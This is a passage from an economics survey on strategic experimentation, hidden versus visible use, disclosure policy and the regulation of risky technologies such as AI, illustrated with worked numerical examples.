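For two users with an initial belief between 0.333 and 0.40, Bonatti and Hörner's cost formula comes to 10p − 2 in the running example. This is the formula for the symmetric equilibrium with visible use, without its last term, 2(1 − p) ln[2p/(1 − p)]. That term is what users save by being able to see each other's use.

| Belief p | Starts at once | Latest start | Cost, hidden use | Cost, visible use | Cost if they decided together | Cost for a lone user |
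|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 29% | 0.10 | 1.40 | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.70 |
| 0.36 | 19% | 0.47 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.80 |
| 0.38 | 9% | 1.13 | 1.80 | 1.55 | 1.52 | 1.90 |
| 0.40 | never starts | – | 2.00 | 1.65 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.42 | never starts | – | 2.00 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 2.00 |

At 0.36, making use visible removes nearly all the loss from free-riding, but hiding it brings back a loss of 0.16 per user. By 0.40, a user gains nothing from having a neighbour.

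Hiding use also removes the encouragement effect. When use was visible, a pioneer would start at a belief of 0.42 because a good start would bring in the neighbour. When use is hidden, the neighbour cannot tell a good start from no start, so the neighbour's belief stays at 0.42 and the neighbour never joins. The pioneer then faces a cost of 2.10, more than the safe option's 2, and does not start.

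When use is visible, each user gains mostly from being seen by the other. Suppose one user in the example could secretly watch the neighbour's machine, while the neighbour still chose a starting date at random. The user would start 0.12 after the neighbour and have an expected cost of about 1.585. This saves 0.015, a tenth of the 0.15 that both users save when each can see the other and both know it. A firm that secretly watched a rival's usage would therefore gain much less than if both firms published their usage.

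### Why more users do not help

At a belief of 0.36, each user's expected cost is 1.60 whether the group has two members or a hundred. Whether a user is indifferent between starting dates depends on the others only through the total amount the user expects them to test. In a larger group, each other user must therefore be less likely to start, or the user would wait. The expected number of other users who start immediately is 0.185 in a group of any size.

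| Users | Chance that a given user starts at once | Chance that anyone does | Latest start | Cost, hidden use | Cost, visible use | Cost if they decided together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5% | 34% | 0.47 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 4.6% | 21% | 0.94 | 1.60 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 19% | 1.06 | 1.60 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.2% | 17% | 1.15 | 1.60 | 0.94 | 0.74 |

A group of a hundred users is only half as likely as a group of two to have a machine running at the start, so an outsider who sees only the failures initially learns more slowly from the larger group. The larger group overtakes the smaller one once everyone has started, because many more machines are then running. For the users, the slower early learning cancels out the gain from faster learning later.

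Visible use becomes more valuable as the group grows. It saves each user 0.15 in a group of two and 0.55 in a group of ten. Free-riding is still severe in the larger group, but each user benefits from the others' testing because an early start by some encourages the rest.

The result applies only when users randomise their starting dates. At a belief of 0.30, two users start immediately, each with an expected cost of 1.20. Three users also start immediately, and the expected cost falls to 1.05 each. With more than about four, users randomise at this belief too, and the expected cost stays at 1.00 each however many join.

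### Why visible use hurts when news is good

When news arrives as successes instead of failures, the ranking of hidden and visible use is reversed, because testing that produces no news makes everyone who knows about it more pessimistic. A user whose testing is visible therefore has a reason to test less, since fruitless testing discourages the neighbours whose help the user wants.

Bonatti and Hörner point out that if use is hidden in Keller and colleagues' model of conclusive successes, users test at full use until they reach the belief at which a lone user would stop. When use is visible, users in the symmetric equilibrium do the same total amount of testing if no success arrives, but spread it over an unlimited time. Suppose again that the numbers in the running example stand for gains, and that two users start out believing the option is bad with 80% probability. Each user's expected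 payoff is 2.15 if use is visible, 2.25 if it is hidden, and 2.31 if they decide together.

Rules that reveal use can therefore speed up the search for a hidden danger but slow the search for a hidden benefit. Bonatti and Hörner connect their result with the US Food and Drug Administration's system for identifying individual medical devices, which provides information on how widely a device is used as well as on outcomes. If doctors knew how many devices had failed but not how many were in use, they would be in the position of the users in this model. The comparison assumes that doctors are waiting for bad news, which fits a device with a known benefit and an uncertain complication rate better than one that may not work at all.

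These results concern hidden use with public outcomes. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs*, studied the opposite case, in which users see each other's choices but not their successes. They found that users may test as much as they would if they decided together, provided that a success is not too likely in any one round. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, studied a similar game without direct communication. They found that users never test less than they would with public outcomes and sometimes test more than is efficient, because a user who keeps going may appear to have had a success.

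### A mediator, or shared losses

Because users may be unwilling to reveal what they do, Bonatti and Hörner consider a weaker remedy in which a neutral mediator, such as a trade association, privately recommends a starting date to each user. The mediator cannot enforce its recommendations, so each user must find it worthwhile to follow them.

Such a mediator can help because scattered starting dates raise the users' average expected cost. Suppose a coin toss in the running example determines whether both users start immediately or both wait until 0.47. Their average expected cost is 1.545. If the coin toss instead determines which user starts immediately and which waits until 0.47, the average is 1.570. Each user has the same chance of each date in both cases, so the difference comes only from whether the dates match.

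The mediator cannot match the two users' start dates perfectly, because a user who is told to start now, and knows that the neighbour has received the same message, would rather wait another 0.12. Bonatti and Hörner show that some positive correlation between the dates is still possible and lowers the users' costs. Their proof covers two users, small departures from independent dates and one family of joint distributions, with a little background information added. They could not find the best scheme, and they do not say how large the saving might be. No scheme of this kind gets anyone to start above 0.40.

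An earlier draft by Bonatti and Hörner describes a stronger remedy, a group insurance scheme in which the other users pay part of the loss from each breakdown. With the right amount of compensation, users behave as they would if they decided together, whether or not they can see each other's use. In the running example, the neighbour would pay 2 of the 8 that a failure costs. A user who runs the machine until the first failure then has an expected cost of 4p, regardless of what the neighbour does. If only the user is running a machine, the user pays 6 for the first failure. If the neighbour is running one too, the first failure comes sooner, but it may be the neighbour's and cost the user only 2. The user therefore has no reason to guess when the neighbour will start, and starts whenever the belief is below the efficient cutoff of 0.50.

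A subsidy from outside the group could also persuade users to test more, but Bonatti and Hörner note that it would leave users' starting dates uncoordinated. The insurance scheme requires users to be able to prove a failure and agree on what it cost. They do not have to prove how much they used the machine, which they were unwilling to reveal.

### Evidence from uneven adoption

In the model, identical users with access to the same public news adopt a technology at different times. Bonatti and Hörner call the evidence on adoption "broadly consistent" with this prediction. They cite Skinner and Staiger, who in 2007 documented how American states differed in adopting hybrid corn, tractors, computers and beta-blockers (a type of heart drug), and suggested barriers to information as a possible explanation. They also cite work by Covert on oil companies that were slow to learn which inputs worked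 best in fracking.

This evidence is only suggestive. States differ in their farms, incomes and hospitals, so they would adopt at different times even if everyone were perfectly informed. Farmers who tried hybrid corn were probably looking for better harvests as much as watching for disasters, and in the good-news version of the model, hidden use does not make users start at different times. Adoption is also uneven when users take turns and can see one another's use, so uneven adoption is not specific evidence of hidden use.

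The model makes narrower predictions that would be more informative to test. Starting dates should cluster at the beginning and end of the adoption period, and users who began earlier should be more confident in the technology even when nobody has reported a failure. Publishing usage figures should lead people to start earlier with technologies whose failures they fear. To test these predictions, researchers would need records of use that users did not have at the time and a measure of each user's beliefs. The adoption studies that Bonatti and Hörner cite were not designed to distinguish these effects from ordinary differences between users.

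## Many small adopters who can wait

Each user in the models so far supplied a noticeable part of the evidence. But a patient considering a new operation decides only once, and one more operation adds little to what everyone knows. Free-riding then means waiting for others to go first. Chen, Eraslan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Feedback Dynamics Against Free-Riding in Collective Experimentation*, cite a survey in which 31% of the public said they would wait to see how a COVID-19 vaccine worked for other people before getting it themselves.

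Frick and Ishii (2024), in *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners*, model a large population of identical people who can wait in this way. Each person gets opportunities to adopt at random times, at a rate ρ, as when someone finds a convenient week for elective surgery. At each opportunity, they either adopt for good or wait for the next one. Adopting is worth 1 if the product is good and −1 if it is bad, so if the product is bad with probability p, the expected value of adopting is 1 − 2p. Someone who could learn nothing by waiting would adopt whenever p was below 0.5.

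If the product is bad, new adopters generate public failures at a rate λn, where n is the number of people adopting per unit of time. A good product never produces a public failure, so the first one ends adoption. An outside source, such as a watchdog agency, may also discover that the product is bad, at a rate ε.

This model has no encouragement effect, because a single adopter cannot change anyone else's belief and a person who has adopted has no further use for other people's results. In Keller and Rady's model, neighbours raise the belief at which users start. Here, if there is no outside source, nobody adopts at a belief above 0.5, however large the population.

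### Why some people adopt while others wait

Waiting for a short time dt delays an expected gain of 1 − 2p, which costs r(1 − 2p)dt. It also gives a person the chance to avoid a loss of 1 if a failure becomes public in that time, which happens with probability pλn dt. The two are equal when

n = r(1 − 2p) / (λp).

If more people than this adopted, everyone would prefer to wait for the news they produced, and if fewer did, nobody would. So some people take their opportunity and others let it pass, even though they are identical and hold the same belief. An outside source reduces n by ε/λ because it supplies some of the news that makes waiting attractive.

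For example, let r = 1 and ρ = 4, so an opportunity comes every quarter of a period on average. Suppose the initial belief is 0.40, there is no outside source, and a bad product would cause two public failures on average if the whole population adopted it. Frick and Ishii call this last number, λ times the population size, the potential for social learning.

At first, only about 6% of the people who get an opportunity take it. As time passes without a failure, the belief falls and this share rises. By time 0.64, the belief is 0.27, 29% of the population has adopted, and 30% of those who get an opportunity take it. Too few people then remain to produce enough news to justify waiting, so everyone left adopts at the first opportunity.

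A phase of partial adoption requires people who are patient and not too optimistic. In the example, anyone who put the probability that the product is bad below 1/6 would adopt at once, whatever the others did. Partial adoption also requires enough potential for social learning, which here means more than 0.31 expected failures. With an outside source of news, there may be an earlier phase in which nobody adopts. If a watchdog would discover a bad product at a rate of 0.5, a large population that put this probability above 0.40 would wait until the lack of bad news from the watchdog lowered it to 0.40.

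### S-shaped and concave adoption curves

An adoption curve shows the share of the population that has adopted by each date. During partial adoption, the curve becomes steeper over time. As people grow more optimistic, they give up more by waiting, and waiting is less likely to save them from a bad product. They remain indifferent between adopting and waiting only if news arrives faster, so the rate of adoption must rise. Once everyone adopts at the first opportunity, the curve flattens because fewer people are left to adopt. The whole curve is therefore S-shaped, unless a failure stops adoption early.

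Frick and Ishii prove that there is no partial adoption when news arrives as conclusive successes. A person who is already willing to adopt can gain from waiting only if the news might change their mind. A failure could do that, but a success would only confirm the decision after a delay. So everyone adopts at the first opportunity until the lack of successes has made them too pessimistic, and then adoption stops. The adoption curve is concave, steepest at the beginning and flattening from then on.

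If news arrived as successes instead of failures, the belief in the example would rise from 0.40 to 0.50 after only 0.06 of a period, when 20% of the population had adopted. If a success had come by then, the rest would adopt along the same concave curve. Otherwise adoption would stop there, which happens to a good product two-thirds of the time. Outside reviewers can restart adoption by reporting a success later, which produces a second concave burst. They also make people stop adopting sooner, because it is worth waiting for a review.

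| How news arrives | Conditions | Adoption curve |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | Patient people, not too optimistic, and much potential for social learning | S-shaped until a failure |
| Failures | Very optimistic or impatient people, or little potential for social learning | Concave until a failure |
| Successes | Any | Concave, in one burst or two |

Real adoption curves are often S-shaped. In an earlier version of the paper, *Innovation Adoption by Forward-Looking Social Learners* (2015), Frick and Ishii give the example of microwave ovens. Few American households bought them in the early 1970s, when many people feared radiation leaks, even though prices were falling. They also cite weight-loss surgery, which surgeons worldwide performed 40,000 times in 1998 and 344,221 times in 2008, after which the number levelled off.

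These curves are weak evidence for the model. Products that nobody fears also follow S-shaped adoption curves, for instance because people copy their neighbours or value the product differently. Also, even worthwhile surgery has complications, so a single failure does not prove that a procedure is not worthwhile. Frick and Ishii offer their explanation as an addition to the existing ones.

### When more news does not help

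The model makes a more distinctive prediction about what happens when adopters can share their experiences more easily. Suppose a bad product would lead to 2 publicly known failures without a new website and 10 with it.

| Time without a failure | Belief (2 failures) | Adopted (2 failures) | Belief (10 failures) | Adopted (10 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 20% | 0.31 | 4% |
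| 0.8 | 0.16 | 63% | 0.21 | 9% |
| 1.0 | 0.11 | 84% | 0.004 | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.09 | 98% | below 0.001 | 94% |

Until time 0.64, people learn equally fast with and without the website, because each adopter reveals more with it but proportionally fewer people adopt. Between 0.64 and about 0.85, people learn more slowly with the website, because they are still waiting for one another when they would all be adopting without it. After that, they learn faster with it. At every date, fewer people have adopted with the website than without it, whether the product is good or bad.

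The website does not change anyone's expected payoff. At the start, people are indifferent between adopting and waiting, so waiting is worth the same as adopting immediately, which is 1 − 2p, or 0.20.

| Failures a bad product would cause | Expected payoff | Expected payoff if people decided together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
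| No limit | 0.20 | 0.48 |

Frick and Ishii call this a saturation effect. More social learning helps until people begin to wait for one another, after which the extra delay cancels the whole gain. In Bonatti and Hörner's model, users who hide their use also gain nothing from a larger group.

More social learning can even leave some people worse off and nobody better off. Suppose a few people are more impatient than the rest and adopt at their first opportunity, with or without the website. If that opportunity comes between 0.64 and 0.85, they are less well informed because of the website. They gain from faster learning after 0.85, but give less weight to those later dates. Their loss in the example is below 0.001, so it matters more as a counterexample than as a practical concern.

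Saturation does not occur when news arrives as successes. If there is an outside source of news, more social learning makes people learn faster and raises their payoff. Without an outside source, more social learning does not affect their payoff, which stays at 0.16 in the example, because after a success people do what they were about to do anyway.

Field studies offer some support for strategic waiting. Frick and Ishii cite a 2006 study by Bandiera and Rasul, which found that farmers in Mozambique who knew many adopters of a new crop could be less likely to adopt it early. This fits the prediction that adoption takes longer in larger communities. But as with hybrid corn, good harvests probably mattered too, so the study is not a clean test of the bad-news model.

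### Publishing failures at once and successes late

If the prospect of news makes people wait, an authority that controls the news might speed up adoption. *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) studies an authority that wants to maximise the population's total welfare. The authority sees every failure and success and announces in advance when it will publish each kind of evidence. It can delay or suppress evidence but cannot invent any. People differ in how patient they are and can adopt at any moment. A single failure or success is conclusive.

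The best policy is to publish failures immediately and hold back successes until a fixed date, because a failure changes whether someone who is ready to adopt should do so, while a success can only make them adopt sooner.

Withholding successes speeds up adoption. Waiting becomes less attractive because people can no longer hope to hear of an early success. They also grow more optimistic when they hear nothing, because silence now means only that no failure has occurred, whereas if the authority published everything, it would also mean that no success had occurred. Because people adopt sooner, they also discover a bad product sooner.

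Suppose nearly everyone has a discount rate of 1 and the initial belief is 0.40. If they all adopted, a bad product would cause one public failure on average and a good product one public success. When both failures and successes are published, no news is equally likely for either product, so the belief stays at 0.40 and they take two periods to all adopt. When successes are withheld, the belief falls to 0.20 and they have all adopted after 0.82 of a period.

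Only the people who adopt later benefit. A few people with a discount rate of 0.5 would wait until the others had finished adopting, and their expected payoff rises from 0.286 to 0.301. The majority's expected payoff is 0.20 under both policies, because the first of them must be willing to adopt at the start, before any news, and the rest do as well as the first. The most impatient people do equally well under both policies and everyone else gains, although Knoepfle and Salmi describe their policy as making everyone better off.

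The date for publishing successes matters most when good products generate much more news than bad ones. If the authority published everything, the absence of news would then discourage people, and adoption would stop before enough of them had tried the product. The authority can keep adoption going by holding back successes, but it has to publish them eventually because people who are still undecided will adopt only after a success. The date must be late enough that earlier adopters do not wait for it, so there is a period before it when nobody adopts and nothing is published.

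Knoepfle and Salmi prove that, for any given schedule of good news, no policy can reveal more bad news by any date than immediate publication does. Immediate publication does lead people to delay adopting so that they can hear about failures first. If the authority published nothing, everyone who was going to adopt would do so at once, and the evidence would appear sooner, but there would be nobody left to warn. If the authority promised a larger release at some later date, people would wait for it, and there would be less evidence to release.

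### What the policy requires

The authority must be able to keep its promise to withhold successes. An early success proves that the product is good, so there is nothing left to learn and the delay only hurts those who are still waiting. An authority that cared about them would want to publish, but if people expected this, they would go back to waiting. Promises matter for bad news too, especially if the publisher wants people to be optimistic. In the equilibrium that *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) describes, a sender who chooses when to disclose releases bad evidence late or never.

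The authority must also see all outcomes and be the only source of news about them. That is plausible for a clinical trial, where the organisers hold the data, but much less so for a consumer product, because satisfied buyers will tell others about it. Finally, people must differ. If they were identical, their expected payoff would be the same under every policy that kept the first of them willing to adopt at the start.

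### How far this supports prompt reporting rules

Knoepfle and Salmi connect their result to the rules for medical trials, which require researchers to report severe side effects at once but often let them publish the benefits only at the end. They argue that such rules do not conflict with speeding up adoption. They claim only that prompt reporting of failures does no harm when the authority also controls the release of good news. If a seller may advertise successes immediately, a duty to report failures leads to full publication, the benchmark that their policy improves on.

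Full publication is still much better than secrecy for the more patient people. In the example, if nobody published anything, everyone would adopt at once with an expected payoff of 0.20. Full publication raises the more patient people's payoff to 0.286, and withholding successes adds only another 0.015. The majority receive 0.20 in all three cases. This is a reason to publish failures, but in the model only the more patient people benefit.

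Other models reach different conclusions about bad news. In one, by Chen and colleagues, people differ in how much they value the product, and an authority can issue vague warnings. Suppose a vaccine has a 40% chance of being bad, and a bad vaccine does harm worth 1 to each person who takes it. Half the population values the vaccine at 0.6 and half at 0.3. If the first half take a bad vaccine, the authority has a 50% chance of finding out before the second half decide. People do not mind waiting, so if the authority publishes everything it learns, the half who value the vaccine more wait for news. Nobody then takes the vaccine, so no news arrives.

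The authority can avoid this by also issuing a warning in two out of every seven cases in which it has seen no bad news. A warning then raises the belief only to 0.60, at which the keen half are still willing to take the vaccine, so they have no reason to wait for the warning. If there is no warning, the belief falls to 0.25, and the hesitant half take the vaccine too. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference from Knoepfle and Salmi's result to whether people differ in their valuations or their patience. Knoepfle and Salmi attribute it to the deadline for adopting in Chen and colleagues' model.

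Lyu and Liao (2026), in *Information Design for Social Learning with Patient Agents*, depart further from prompt reporting. In their model, a new group of people arrives in each period, and the best policy may continue to recommend adoption after conclusive bad news. Randomly delaying the bad news reduces what early arrivals could gain by waiting. Knoepfle and Salmi state that their limit on the speed of bad news also holds when people arrive at different times, so the timing of arrivals cannot fully explain the difference. A likely reason is that everyone present in Lyu and Liao's model acts alike, so they cannot adopt gradually. In Knoepfle and Salmi's model, gradual adoption keeps evidence coming under full publication.

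The policies with false alarms or delayed bad news are hard to recommend in practice. They rely on people to keep following an authority they know will sometimes mislead them, and under Lyu and Liao's policy, the authority knowingly lets some people adopt a bad product for the benefit of others. Knoepfle and Salmi note that doctors' duty of care would probably rule out suppressing signs of danger.

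All these models also treat adoption as final, so in them a failure report can help only people who have not yet adopted. In practice, someone who owns a dangerous appliance can unplug it, and a patient can stop taking a drug. Prompt reports about such products also help people who adopted early, so they are worth more than the models imply.

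## When the damage falls on others or cannot be undone

In all the models so far, the people who use the risky option also bear its losses, and in most they can stop after a failure. But a firm's failures often harm its customers or neighbours, and some damage continues after the firm stops.

### Firms that pay half the damage

Suppose the two users in the running example are firms that bear only half the cost of each breakdown, so that outsiders bear 4 of the total cost of 8. Keller and Rady do not consider this case, but the figures here are based on their formulas, with h = 4 for the firms and h = 8 for society.

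The highest belief at which both firms run the machine at full use is now

(3 × 2) / (4 + 2 + 4) = 0.60,

compared with 0.333 when they paid for everything. They use it partly up to about 0.72. The efficient cutoff is still 0.50, because society as a whole still loses 8 each time a machine fails.

| Belief p | Cost to each firm | Cost to outsiders, per firm | Total per firm | Total per firm if firms pay for all damage |
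|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.55 | 1.47 | 0.73 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 2.40 | 2.00 |

At a belief of 0.60, each firm saves 0.40 compared with the safe option, but outsiders lose twice as much. Each firm would still like the other to do the testing, and the two would test at beliefs up to 0.75 if they considered only their joint costs. Free-riding therefore persists, but it no longer means there is too little experimentation.

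At a belief of 0.45, the total cost is lower when the firms escape half the damage, because smaller losses from failure overcome the free-riding that otherwise holds back testing. Outsiders bear that half of the damage, however, and get nothing from the improvement in this example.

Changing the firms' share of the damage cannot remove both problems. If they bore 5 of the 8, they would stop full use at exactly 0.50 but still do some testing up to about 0.63. The insurance scheme in Bonatti and Hörner's earlier draft avoided this difficulty because the users shared the whole loss among themselves.

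### A technology that may harm every sector

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) study damage that firms may not have to pay for and may be unable to stop. In their model, each sector of the economy uses either an old technology or a new one, such as generative AI. Both improve over time, but the new one improves faster.

The new technology may also lead to a disaster, and nobody knows at first whether it will. If it will, the disaster arrives at a random time, at rate λ. From then on, every sector that uses the new technology does damage in proportion to the technology's productivity. Sectors go back to the old technology if they can, but a sector that was using the new one is locked in with probability η. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after finding that they harm learning.

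As in the breakdown model, the belief p that the technology is bad falls while nothing goes wrong, but here it falls at the same speed regardless of how many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption mainly for simplicity, though they argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. Under this assumption, a sector's adoption adds no information, so sectors have no reason to experiment and cannot free-ride on each other's experiments.

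Let A be a sector's current output with the old technology and B its output with the new one, and let a and b be their growth rates. If damage is δ times B and the discount rate is r, a planner who cares about everyone should let the sector adopt when

B − A > pλη [A/(r − a) + (δ − 1)B/(r − b)].

The left side is the extra output now. The right side is the rate at which the planner expects a disaster, times the chance of being locked in, times the lasting loss. That loss is the old output that the sector can no longer produce plus the damage in excess of its new output. The planner is cautious only because sectors might be locked in. If every sector could switch back, η would be zero and each should adopt as soon as the new technology was more productive.

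### Why adoption starts slowly and speeds up

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the rule with a discount rate of 4%, growth of 2% in the old technology, and two technologies that are equally productive at the start. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology would be locked in, and damage is spread evenly between one and five times a sector's output. They start with a 20% probability of disaster, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to include lesser disasters.

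Their formulas give the following shares of sectors that should have adopted the new technology if no disaster has occurred.

| Years | Probability of disaster | Adopted, new technology grows 2.6% a year | Adopted, new technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
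| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The sectors that would do the least damage adopt first, and more harmful ones follow as the probability of disaster falls. Adoption is gradual only because sectors differ. Identical sectors would also wait, but they would all adopt at the same time.

The curve becomes steeper because the planner weighs the product of probability and damage. Once a disaster is unlikely, halving its probability lets the planner accept roughly twice as much excess damage. Each halving takes about 14 years, so the acceptable damage rises in larger and larger steps, and each step admits more sectors than the last. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that this acceleration eventually sets in, although the condition for it in their third proposition has the inequality reversed.

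This shape depends on how the sectors differ. If the technology did the same damage in every sector but benefited some more than others, learning would tend to make the adoption curve concave. The argument for delay therefore applies more generally than the argument for adoption that starts slowly and speeds up.

### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology enters its first sectors after 9 years instead of 18, but takes 59 years instead of 43 to reach every sector. After about 22 years, fewer sectors should be using it than would be using the slower-growing one.

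Optimal adoption falls to zero as the technology's growth rate approaches the discount rate, because a locked-in sector's damage grows with the technology. At a 4% discount rate, damage that starts at 1 per year and continues forever has a present value of 1/(0.04 − 0.026), or about 71, if the technology grows at 2.6% a year. If it grows at 3.8%, the present value is 500. A sector that waits loses only the extra output it could have produced in the meantime, because the technology keeps improving whether or not that sector uses it.

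If a disaster did a fixed amount of damage regardless of how productive the technology had become, the result would reverse and faster growth would speed up adoption, as Acemoglu and Lensman show in an appendix. They consider proportional damage more natural for AI, since people can do more harm by misusing a more capable system. This is plausible for disinformation or cyberattacks, but the surprising result depends on this assumption about the technology.

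The planner also has to know how much damage each sector would do. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that this model does not cover learning about the size of damages, and asks what happens if a regulator greatly overestimates the damage from a catastrophe. Overestimating its probability can also delay adoption. If the initial probability in the slower-growth example were 10% instead of 20%, all sectors should have adopted after about 32 years, so a regulator who mistakenly doubled it would delay full adoption by 11 years.

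### Why one rule for all sectors is not enough

Private firms adopt too early in this model because they count only part of the damage. In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's examples, firms in a sector where the damage would be 4 times output act as if it would be only 2 times output, the square root of the true multiple. With the slower-growing technology, every sector then adopts within about 31 years instead of 43.

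A tax on using the new technology can correct this if each sector pays its own rate, equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. The regulator would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set these rates. A single tax for all sectors is simpler, but it delays adoption without changing the order in which sectors adopt.

Suppose social media companies would cause 5 units of damage but bear only 1, while hospitals would cause 2 and bear 1.5. The social media companies adopt the technology first, even though they are more dangerous users. Any uniform tax high enough to deter them also deters the hospitals. A uniform tax can produce the best result only if the sectors that cause more damage also bear more damage themselves.

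Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely and bars the others from using it until a set date. A sandbox can always improve on no regulation when firms ignore some of the damage, and it can let hospitals adopt the technology before social media companies do. The regulator still has to rank sectors by the harm they might do. Combining the sandbox with a uniform tax is generally better than using either alone, since the tax can delay adoption by some of the firms that the sandbox leaves free.

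### Evidence from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) disputes the assumption that evidence arrives with time alone, which he calls "lab learning". He compares it with a model in which society can discover harm only by using the technology.

Gans's model has one planner and two periods. If the technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of activity that uses it. The planner therefore learns for certain whether it is harmful only at full use, and learns nothing if no activity uses it. Gans treats fully reversible and fully irreversible adoption as separate cases, whereas in Acemoglu and Lensman's model some sectors are locked in at random.

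The running example illustrates his result. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 2 per period and, if harmful, also does damage of 8, for a net loss of 6. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. A laboratory, if there is one, has a 50% chance of detecting harm in the first period. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt the technology whenever they believed the probability that it was harmful was below 0.25.

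| How evidence arrives | Can adoption be reversed? | Best first-period use at p = 0.20 | Best first-period use at p = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | Yes or no | 100% | 0% |
| Only through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Only through use | No | 69% | 45% |
| With time alone | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| With time alone | No | 0% | 0% |

(Some formulas in Gans's 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips. These figures come from solving his model directly, and they agree with his qualitative conclusions.)

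For a given benefit, damage and initial belief, the best policy depends on how evidence arrives and whether adoption can be reversed. If evidence comes only from use and the planner can withdraw the technology, even a pessimistic planner should adopt it fully to find out whether it is harmful. Keller and Rady's lone user tests above the myopic cutoff for the same reason. Even an optimistic planner should wait if evidence comes with time and adoption is permanent, which is closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's case.

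When a planner can learn about harm only through use, and adoption is permanent, the planner should choose an intermediate level of use. More use makes the planner more likely to discover the harm before adopting everywhere, but it also increases the irreversible harm. An optimistic planner should therefore adopt less than if there were nothing to learn, and a mildly pessimistic one should adopt more.

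The two papers therefore disagree less than their recommendations suggest, and mainly about where the evidence comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman would not delay a fully reversible technology that was already more productive, and in Gans's analysis an optimist would be cautious about an irreversible one.

### What each side can answer

Gans accepts that laboratory tests work well for drugs, building materials and other products that behave in use much as they do in tests. He doubts that tests work as well for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm may appear harmless in a short trial but change behaviour once it is widespread, so a test could miss the harm. Generative AI may at first discourage students by making assessment harder but later offer them better ways to learn, so a test could just as easily delay a useful technology.

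His model may make learning from use look easier than it is, however, because one period of full use is enough to reveal any harm. If the harm takes years to appear, a rapid rollout could leave many people dependent on the technology before there was much evidence. Acemoglu and Lensman raise this kind of concern about schools.

Their paper came before Gans's, so it does not answer him directly, although they thank him for comments. In their closing remarks, they acknowledge that early adoption may help society learn or may increase the risk. They suggest trying the technology in a few sectors or for different purposes, but leave the analysis to later work. Their sandbox already starts with the least harmful sectors. If using the technology generated evidence, the sandbox would provide some while exposing little of the economy to lock-in, but that evidence might not apply to sectors that used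 the technology differently.

A pilot offers a similar compromise for a single firm. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI. In the model, the more a firm learns from full production rather than from pilots, the stronger its reason to deploy at once instead of in stages. Full deployment may teach little of lasting value, though, if the lessons apply only to a system that the firm will soon replace. The model covers the firm's own returns and not harm to others, but a regulator who approves early use in order to learn faces the same question of how much that use will teach.

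Gans also considers spending in advance to reduce the damage, as Boeing did with its steel battery box. If society learns through reversible use, this spending makes learning less urgent because there is less damage to avoid. If evidence comes with time and adoption is permanent, the same spending makes it safer to adopt before the evidence is complete.

Gans leaves out competition between firms and assumes a single government. With several governments, each could learn from technologies that others had allowed, which he notes usually leads to too little learning. Regulators would then free-ride on one another. A country might wait for its neighbours to try a technology, even while its own firms wanted to adopt it too quickly because they pay for only part of the damage.

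### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a firm can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. Evidence depends on both scale and elapsed time, and the two can interact. A side effect may become visible only when many people have used a technology for a long time, so a brief large trial and a long small one may both miss it.

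The firm cares less about the harm than society does, or gains more from success, and it may know things the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's in these ways. The best rule is a cap on scale that the regulator revises as public evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and lets the firm choose freely below it.

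The regulator does not need to force the firm to go faster. The firm is more willing than society to take risks, so if it stays below the cap, it has a reason that society would share, such as private bad news or a wish to learn more before taking a step it cannot reverse. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the cap is also the only rule that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

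The theorem concerns a single firm, but a cap would also work in the two-firm illustration. The regulator could prohibit the machine at beliefs above 0.50 and let the firms choose below that, where both already want to use it fully. A cap would not help if the firms paid for all the damage, because they would then test too little.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's result does not settle the dispute over speed. The cap may rise quickly if use is informative and slowly if waiting is informative, and the regulator has to know which is true before setting the cap. The model also has no sectors, so it does not address the order in which they adopt. Writing a month before the AI incidents of July 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo look back at a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development and judge it premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

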